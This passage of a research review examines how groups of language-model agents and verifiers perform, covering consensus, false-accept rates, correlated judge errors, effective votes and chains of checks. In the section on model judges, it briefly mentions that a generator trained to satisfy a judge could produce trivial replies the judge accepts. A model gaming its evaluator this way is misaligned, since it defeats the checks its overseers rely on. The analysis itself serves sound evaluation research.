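In larger groups that revised their answers together, the starting majority usually decided the outcome. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time when most members started right, and at most 32% of the time when most started wrong. A correct minority lost in 71% to 100% of cases, though each of these percentages comes from only about 5 to 21 questions. Groups of 24 did no better than groups of 6.

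Hu points out that letting models make good changes while blocking bad ones is as hard as knowing which first answers were right, since a change does harm exactly when the first answer was right. Hu tested signals such as the model's stated confidence and its internal activity, and scored each by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions.

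Hao and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-4o. For the 20% of answers they predicted were most likely to change, they added an instruction to think independently. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

Hu's argument applies only to signals that the model already has. Looking up a document, running a test or working through the problem again from scratch may reveal which answer is right before the model keeps or changes its own.

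### Do groups of agents multiply errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, including web research, software repair and financial analysis. In an independent group, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised group has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised group, the agents debate. A hybrid group has an orchestrator but also allows some direct discussion between agents. All the systems had the same total computing budget.

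The study reports that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of failure rates. The single agents failed 53% of their tasks, so even a group that failed every task would have less than twice their failure rate.

In the paper's current version, the researchers call the figures *trace-level* error amplification, defined as the extra computation caused by coordination failures. They estimated it from the tokens in each run's record. A separate *task-level* factor is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The last column below shows that ratio, calculated from the paper's average success rates.

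| System | Trace-level factor | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The paper gives the task-level factor as roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but on these averages only the independent groups reach 1.1. The independent agents never read one another's work, so the figure of 17.2 can't measure how much one agent's mistake misleads another. The trace-level factor did not by itself predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the systems' other properties.

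The success rates support the more modest conclusion that combining several agents' work without checking it gave worse results than using one agent. Adding an orchestrator or a debate brought performance back to about the level of one agent.

### Tasks that benefit from exchange

Those averages combine large gains with large losses. In financial analysis, centralised groups solved 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for single agents. One agent could read company filings while another searched the news and a third looked at operations, so each gave the orchestrator information the others didn't have.

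In PlanCraft, which involves making objects in Minecraft, centralised groups solved 28.2% of tasks and single agents solved 56.8%. Each step depends on the one before. The groups gave one agent the job of finding a recipe and another the job of checking the inventory, although a single agent could do both at once. With a fixed computation budget, messages between the agents left less for the task itself.

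Groups also did worse where a single agent was already fairly successful. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. In software repair, where single agents solved 52.2% of tasks, all four kinds of group solved slightly fewer. This agrees with the break-even condition. The 45% figure may not hold elsewhere, because it depends on these tasks and the shared budget, and two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks per system.

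Combining different models did not reliably help. In 13 further tests on web research, mixed groups with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups of only the stronger model. Mixed groups that debated scored 2.0 points higher, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger member. In Hu's three runs on TruthfulQA, groups of different models scored 60% to 66%, while their best member scored 71% to 77%.

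## Verifiers that accept or reject answers

A verifier can improve on the generator only by selecting among the generator's answers. The generator answers the same question several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and the system returns either an answer the verifier accepted or the one the verifier scored highest.

Choosing among sampled answers works only if at least one of them is right and the system picks it. *Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is right, and no selection method can have an accuracy higher than this.

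### Sound and fallible verifiers

A *sound* verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so its false-accept rate, α, is zero. The main examples are proof checkers such as Lean. A sound verifier may still reject right answers, for instance by running out of time on a long proof. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because the system can keep sampling until a right answer passes.

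Even a sound verifier can't guarantee that a formal statement matches what its author meant. If the statement's assumptions contradict one another, a valid proof of it establishes nothing useful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five sets of formal problems. Some statements were empty, some could not be proved, and some checking software had loopholes. The survey also describes a system that translated ordinary answers into formal language before proving them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, so the translation step let wrong answers past a sound checker.

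Other verifiers are fallible to begin with. Unit tests check a program only on the inputs they include. In an example from Stroebl and colleagues, a program meant to return the positive numbers in a list wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Tests can also reject correct programs. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) examined 122 contest problems and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct. Some of these problems had several valid outputs, but the tests accepted only one.

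Language-model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Gupta and Joshi report a false-accept rate of 33.6% for one model judge, which also rejected 16.2% of right answers. A program that compared final answers with a reference accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, but such a program can't check questions that have no reference answer. Some judges even accept a reply that consists of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted such replies 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. A generator is unlikely to produce them unless its training rewards it for satisfying the judge.

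### The success formula

Suppose that a generator makes N independent attempts at one task, and each has probability p of being right. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability β, the true-accept rate, and a wrong one with probability α. The system returns a random choice among the accepted answers, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success from two quantities:

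a = βp, the chance that an answer is right and accepted

s = βp + α(1 − p), the chance that an answer is accepted at all

The verifier rejects all N answers with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted answer is right with probability a/s, and choosing at random among several accepted answers doesn't change that probability. Multiplying the two gives

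success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches one but a/s stays the same, so a/s is the upper limit on success. It equals the verifier's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right. The table shows three cases with β = 0.9.

| p | α | 1 answer | 5 answers | 10 answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
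| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

In the last row, 100 answers would include a right one 99% of the time, but the system would return a right answer only 32% of the time. With a sound verifier and the same β, it would do so 99% of the time.

The ceiling is another case of Bayes' rule. In terms of odds,

odds that an accepted answer is right = (β/α) × p/(1 − p)

The generator's accuracy, p, is the prior probability that an answer is right. Acceptance by the verifier is evidence with a likelihood ratio of β/α, which is 9 in the first and last rows. If p is 0.05, the verifier's acceptance rate for right answers would have to be 361 times its rate for wrong ones for 95% of accepted answers to be right.

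A verifier can lower the success rate when there is only one answer, because rejecting a right answer leaves nothing to return. Iyengar found this with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The agent resolved 32.5% of the issues in one attempt without a verifier. Returning the attempt only if a model scored it at least 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%. The best policy used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

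However, returning nothing may be better than returning a wrong answer. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, returning an accepted answer is better than returning nothing only when the precision, a/s, is above c/(c + 1). With c = 4, the precision must exceed 0.8, and none of the three cases in the table reaches that.

Lu and colleagues call the difference between the ceiling and the generator's accuracy the *verifier gain*. They compared it with the actual improvement for all 144 generator-verifier pairings of 12 models. Each generator kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer or it reached a limit on attempts. The predicted and actual gains agreed more closely with a limit of ten attempts than with three, as one would expect for a ceiling. In a wider comparison of 21 models, the gains were smallest when a model verified its own answers.

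The formula applies to one task at a time, so using a benchmark's average accuracy gives the wrong result. On a sample of 128 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Iyengar calculates only 61% from the success rates on individual problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. The false-accept rate also varies between answers, and *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that it has to be measured on the generator's own mistakes.

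### Coverage without selection

The figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct come from a dataset that Brown and colleagues released in 2024, with 10,000 answers to each of the 128 MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 answers per problem to 98.44% with all 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing an answer by majority vote, by the top score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41%. In an October 2026 reanalysis, Iyengar likewise found that majority voting stayed near 43%.

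A majority vote can't find rare right answers. If the model gives the right answer 2% of the time and a particular wrong one 10% of the time, more sampling makes the wrong answer more certain to win. The plateau in voting therefore doesn't measure any verifier's false-accept rate. The 98% may also overstate what a better verifier could achieve, because the scoring checked only final answers, and a model could guess some of those correctly in 10,000 attempts. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that was right 0.27% of the time, reached 57% coverage on MATH with the same number of attempts.

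Brown and colleagues reported much larger gains in programming. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. But the researchers used the same tests to select programs and to grade them, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success.

Later in 2024, Stroebl and colleagues sampled programs for two sets of short tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, and used the original tests as the verifier. They then used much more extensive tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct. For several weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o on these tasks with any number of samples.

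Stroebl and colleagues also varied the penalty for returning a faulty program. When one faulty program cancelled out the benefit of four correct ones, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four models shown, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. Easy tasks usually produce an accepted program within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where p is low and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

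### Stronger generators and false accepts

A more accurate generator raises the ceiling if α and β stay the same, but they usually change. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had each of 15 models judge answers from all 15 without seeing the correct answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts.

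How often verifiers accepted correct answers depended mainly on how hard the problem was. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from the study showing that verifiers rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so they rejected correct answers when their own solutions were wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

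The *true-negative rate*, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects (1 − α), showed no consistent relationship with difficulty but fell sharply as the generator became stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Both Qwen models come from the same developer, and their similarity may account for some of the difference, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had produced a wrong answer, so the pattern does not arise from stronger generators failing on different problems.

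Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in the mistakes that weak and strong generators make. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. A strong generator may miss one case early and then reason consistently from that omission, producing a well-organised but wrong solution. A separate model classified the errors and found fewer surface errors in stronger generators' work.

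As a result, a verifier can help a weak generator much more than a strong one. Suppose that β is 0.9 and that two generators are right 50% and 80% of the time. With the two values of α above, the ceilings are 74% and 81%. At those ceilings, the weak generator would gain 24 points and the strong one only 1, which would reduce the gap between them from 30 points to about 7.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the gap between a weaker and a stronger model narrowed when GPT-4o filtered their answers. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, the gap between Gemma 2 models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters fell from 10.3 points to 2.5. Across whole subject areas, the gaps between most pairs of weak and strong models shrank by 30% to 50%. With strong generators, a better verifier made little difference, and neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by more than about ten points.

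In October 2026, Iyengar reported the same relationship for software tests. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by false-accept rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. MBPP showed the same pattern across ten models. The tests were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the programs.

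Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although they had found more false positives from weaker models. The two results are compatible because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%. If the false-accept rate is 1.5% for the weak model and 31% for the strong one, wrong programs make up 12% of what passes from the weak model but only 3% from the strong one, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

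For verifiers that give scores, part of the effect may come from the choice of threshold. Iyengar examined 19 reward models' scores for MATH-500 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the 70B model's wrong answers than of the 8B model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the 70B model's wrong answers, which is what chance would produce.

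The reward models had apparently given the larger model's answers generally higher scores, whether right or wrong. A developer who changes the generator can correct for this by resetting the threshold, but a suite of pass/fail tests has no threshold. The evidence covers only two generators from one family and one set of problems, so it does not show that a new threshold would remove the effect that Zhou and colleagues found.

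### Choosing the highest score

*Best-of-N* returns the top-scoring answer, so it needs no threshold and always returns something. It also uses differences between answers that an accept/reject verdict would discard. The formula's ceiling no longer applies. With enough samples, the success rate approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores, whereas a/s is the share among all answers above the threshold. Best-of-N therefore does better than a threshold when correctness keeps rising with the score, and worse when a few wrong answers score higher than the right ones.

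In a hypothetical example, a generator is right 30% of the time, and the verifier scores every right answer 8 out of 10. Another 68% of answers are wrong in ordinary ways and score 3. The remaining 2% are wrong but so persuasive that they score 10. Best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, succeeds when the sample contains at least one right answer and no persuasive wrong one. The probability of this is 0.98^N − 0.68^N.

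| Answers sampled | Highest score | Random choice among scores of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

Best-of-N improves at first as N grows, because most sets of eight answers contain a right answer and no wrong one that persuades the verifier. A set of 100 nearly always contains a persuasive wrong answer, and the verifier picks it.

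Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out when this decline can happen. Each threshold gives one pair of values for α and β, and the *ROC curve* plots β against α across all thresholds. If the curve is concave, meaning it never bends upwards, more samples never make best-of-N worse. Best-of-N can decline only if, somewhere on the scale, a higher score is weaker evidence that the answer is right, as with the scores of 10 in the example.

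Dorner and colleagues also compared best-of-N with sampling until an answer passes a threshold. For a single question with a concave curve, the threshold method is at least as accurate for the same average number of samples, provided that the threshold suits that number. It can stop as soon as an answer passes, while best-of-N always generates all N. As the number of samples grows and the threshold rises, both methods approach the same accuracy. In tests on GSM8K and MATH-500, the threshold method was more accurate with few samples, and best-of-N caught up as the number grew. Best-of-N is still easier to run, because the number of samples is known in advance and the system can generate them all at once.

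If the number of attempts is fixed, choosing the highest-scoring attempt can work better than using a threshold. In Iyengar's analysis of the coding agent, choosing the highest score beat all three fixed thresholds whenever there were two or more attempts. With 16 attempts, it resolved 4.4 percentage points more issues than the best threshold. The threshold method gained nothing from stopping early in this comparison, and it failed whenever it rejected every attempt.

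Results also differed between subjects. Iyengar used scores from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, to choose among answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% achieved with a single judge call per answer. The scores and the judges' verdicts came from different verifiers, so these figures do not isolate the effect of choosing the highest score.

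A trial with few samples can't establish which verifier will be best with many. Dorner and colleagues proved that two verifiers can perform almost identically up to any number of samples and then diverge, with one approaching 100% accuracy and the other zero. Early gains depend on how well a verifier screens out poor answers, while later gains depend on how reliable its highest scores are. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost the same best-of-N results with up to three samples, but their results diverged as the number grew.

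## Shared mistakes and what they do to a stack of checks

Adding a second verifier is an obvious defence against the first one's false accepts. If two verifiers each accept 30% of wrong answers and make their mistakes independently, only 9% of wrong answers get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 30% get past both, and the second verifier adds nothing. Real verifiers fall between these extremes. Their errors are *correlated* when they go wrong on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent.

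### How alike models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so a test of shared mistakes has to exclude those questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's and Stanford University's Helm.

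| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are plausible to almost everyone. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. On HuggingFace, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer and 7.6 points higher when they had the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. According to the fitted model, two models of average accuracy from different developers give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and two models one standard deviation above average do so 74% of the time.

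Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Shared mistakes distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a judge model's answers in place of the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

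Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour similar models even after allowing for accuracy. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each chooses according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is that chance for two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy would predict, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more similar.

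Nine judge models marked 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model). With accuracy held constant, all nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

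Goel and colleagues also found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A strong judge from another company may therefore be less independent than it appears.

### Verifiers and their own errors

If a verifier accepts most of its own wrong answers, it may be lenient towards all models' answers, or its mistakes may be hard for any model to spot. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how convincing each generator's mistakes were.

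All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors from other models, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that accepted half of another model's errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

A preference for familiar wording can't fully explain this. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it produced the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. The verifier had mostly misread the image the same way the generator had. Its approval then adds little evidence and largely counts the same prior twice, as in the "Cerebyx" example.

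*Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking answers to hard maths problems, shows why the controls matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had more trouble rejecting Gemini's wrong answers than those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini may therefore have missed its own errors because they were harder to detect, not because it favoured its own answers.

The problem seems to grow as models improve. When Lu and colleagues compared model families, better problem solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers written by themselves or other models in their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. One possible reason is that newer models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a wrong answer has already passed a model's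 own checks, the same model is likely to approve it again.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The case for a panel of judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every juror is right more than half the time and they vote independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the jury grows. For example, nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions produce a correct majority 90% of the time.

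In the early 1990s, Krishna Ladha extended the Condorcet jury theorem to correlated votes, for which adding jurors may stop improving accuracy. Suppose that 40% of cases are easy and the rest are misleading, and that each juror is right 95% of the time on easy cases and 40% of the time on misleading ones. A single juror is right in 62% of all cases. A very large jury gets almost every easy case right and almost every misleading case wrong, so its accuracy falls to about 40%.

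Software engineers met the same difficulty. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compares using several models to *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avizienis described in 1978. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a vote among the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 by running 27 independently written programs on a million inputs. Individual programs rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict, because different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

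The *effective number of votes* expresses this loss as a single figure. Record each judge's result on each item as 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, and let φ be the average correlation between two judges' records. For k judges,

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent records with equal variance divides the variance by k, but correlation between the records makes the reduction smaller. The effective number of votes is the number of independent records that would give the same variance. It falls from k when φ is 0 to 1 when φ is 1, and for any φ above 0 it approaches 1/φ as k grows.

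In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI collection, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

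All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for nine judges as accurate as these but with independent errors. The table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member on MNLI and three other datasets.

| Test | Panel | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
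|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better reply) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel's lead on MNLI is too small to be meaningful. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges closed less than 1% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges on MNLI, and no stable method closed more than 11% of that gap on any of the four datasets. Asking the judges to reason in writing before they answered raised the correlation on MNLI to 0.456.

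These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the panel. Nobody knows in advance which judge will score best, and people disagreed about many of the sentences, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

Adding more judges does not help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that, by the same formula, 32 models were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes on three tasks of this kind.

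A panel can do at least as well as its best member even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models checked product details in an online catalogue, each with three different prompts. The 21 judges had an average error correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes, but none of them beat the majority vote. An expert checked 100 labels on which all 21 had agreed and found every one correct.

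The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, but not how accurate the judges are or how much they differ in skill. A majority can outvote one outstanding judge, but voting helps when the judges are similarly accurate and have at least some different weaknesses. The catalogue task may also have clearer answers than the task of judging what a sentence implies.

### A chain in which every check must accept

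Many systems return an answer only if several checks all accept it. If the checks are independent, each acceptance is a new piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of β/α. After k acceptances,

odds that the answer is right = prior odds × (β/α)^k

Suppose half of the generator's answers are right, and each check accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. Five independent checks then multiply the odds that an answer is right by (1/0.3)^5, or about 412, so 99.8% of the answers that pass all five should be right.

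This assumes that every wrong answer has the same 30% chance of passing each check. In practice, some errors are obvious and others are convincing. Suppose there are 100 wrong answers, and the 50 obvious ones each have a 10% chance of passing a check while the 50 convincing ones have a 50% chance. The average is still 30%, and about 5 obvious errors and 25 convincing ones pass the first check. The second check then accepts 43% of these 30, because the first has already removed most of the errors that are easy to catch.

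In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) works out the general case. A wrong answer with false-accept rate α passes k checks with probability α^k. If right answers always pass,

odds after k checks = prior odds ÷ average of α^k over the wrong answers

When k is 2 or more, the average of α^k is larger than the kth power of the average α, unless every error has the same α. Assuming independence therefore overstates the combined benefit of two or more checks, but not the benefit of a single check.

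Han measures the variation by the correlation between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer:

ρ = variance of α ÷ (mean α × (1 − mean α))

The table gives Han's example, with prior odds of one, a mean α of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3. Han describes the spread of α with a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The second column follows from that curve.

| Check | Share of remaining wrong answers it accepts | Accuracy if checks were independent | Actual accuracy |
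|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, 4.7% of the returned answers are wrong, about 20 times as many as there would be if the checks were independent. After ten, the error rate is about 3,000 times the rate for independent checks. Each added check still lowers the error rate, but by less and less. In this example, doubling the length of a long chain cuts the error rate to about a third, whereas doubling a chain of independent checks would roughly square the error rate.

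A developer can estimate the correlation by running a check twice on each of the generator's known wrong answers. In Han's simulation of 4,000 wrong answers, this method gave an estimate of 0.27 when the true correlation was 0.30. Han tested the theory only on simulated data. The direction of the effect follows from the mathematics, but its size in a working system depends on how much α varies there.

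### Errors that no check catches

Suppose now that a share c of the wrong answers belongs to a blind spot, so that every check in the chain accepts them. Adding checks can eventually remove all the other errors, but never these. If p is the share of answers that were right to begin with, the most accurate result the chain can approach is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)c)

If half of 1,000 answers are right and the checks share a blind spot covering 10% of errors, 500 right answers and at least 50 wrong ones remain however many checks are added, so accuracy can't exceed 500/550, or about 91%. A better generator raises this ceiling. If 80% of the answers are right at the start, it becomes 800/820, or about 97.6%. This ceiling limits the benefit of adding more checks of the same kind, whereas the single-verifier ceiling discussed earlier limits the benefit of sampling more answers.

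The ceiling is harder to measure than the correlation. Han simulated two sets of errors. In one, 10% of the errors always passed, and in the other, the same 10% passed 97% of the time. The ceilings are 91% and 100%, since repeated checks eventually catch an error that doesn't always pass. With five verdicts on each error, the two sets looked nearly the same, and the difference became clear only with 50. A short trial may therefore show that checks overlap without showing what share of errors more checks could catch.

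### When another check does harm

The calculations so far assume that checks never reject right answers. Real checks reject some, and a chain of them can lose right answers faster than wrong ones. Adding a check improves the accuracy of what passes only if it accepts a larger share of the remaining right answers than of the remaining wrong ones. Knowing whether β is larger than α on average is enough to determine this only for the first check.

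Han gives an example in which checks accept an average of 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Both rates vary from answer to answer, and few right answers are clear enough to pass nearly every time.

| Checks | Accuracy if independent | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 62.3% |

The checks stop improving accuracy after the fifth. The fifth accepts 75.0% of the right answers that reach it and 74.2% of the wrong ones, so it helps very slightly. The sixth accepts 76.5% of the right answers and 77.7% of the wrong ones, so it does harm. By the fifth check, the chain has also discarded 82% of all the right answers, which may be a bigger problem than the loss of accuracy if the generator can't easily produce more.

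A majority vote among checks rejects fewer right answers than a rule that every check must accept, but it can also make the result worse. Voting amplifies the checks' existing tendency to accept or reject an answer. If each check accepts a particular answer 70% of the time, a majority of nine accepts it 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. If each accepts it 30% of the time, the majority accepts it 10% of the time. Voting therefore helps stop errors that most checks reject, but makes errors that most checks accept harder to stop.

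Iyengar derives the exact condition. Replacing one verdict with a majority of k lowers the precision that a system can reach with unlimited samples when

wrong-answer acceptance with k ÷ wrong-answer acceptance with one > right-answer acceptance with k ÷ right-answer acceptance with one

So an increase in false accepts does not by itself make voting harmful, because true accepts may increase by a larger factor.

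Iyengar tested this on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using verdicts from eight language-model judges. Each call went to one of the eight at random, and the system accepted an answer if most of the verdicts on it were favorable.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, nine calls compared with one | 1.05 times as many | 0.75 times as many |
| Right answers accepted, nine calls compared with one | 1.03 times as many | 1.07 times as many |
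| Problems on which nine calls lowered the precision ceiling | 61% | 14% or fewer |
| Change in the share of problems solved | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the vote confirmed them. This did very little harm, and the main drawback was eight wasted calls per answer. On GPQA, most wrong answers were not accepted by most judges, and voting helped more as the number of sampled answers grew from 4 to 64.

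Even on GPQA, extra calls were not always the best use of a fixed budget. Iyengar also compared ways of dividing such a budget, counting a judge call the same as a call that generates an answer. Always using nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best division, and always using one call scored 2.6 points below it. The best division depended on the budget, so a developer would need to test the options on labelled problems to find it.

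### Making the mistakes less alike

If more checks of the same kind stop helping, the alternative is to add one that misses different errors. Suppose, as before, that half of the answers are right and one family of verifiers misses 10% of the errors. If a second family also misses 10%, but only half of those are errors the first family misses, then 5% of the errors escape both. The ceiling rises from 91% to 95%, which no number of extra checks from the first family could achieve.

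#### Other model families

Lu and colleagues found that verification generally brought the largest gains when the verifier came from a different model family than the generator. Gains also fell as the two models' answers became more similar, which suggests that family matters mainly as a rough guide to similarity.

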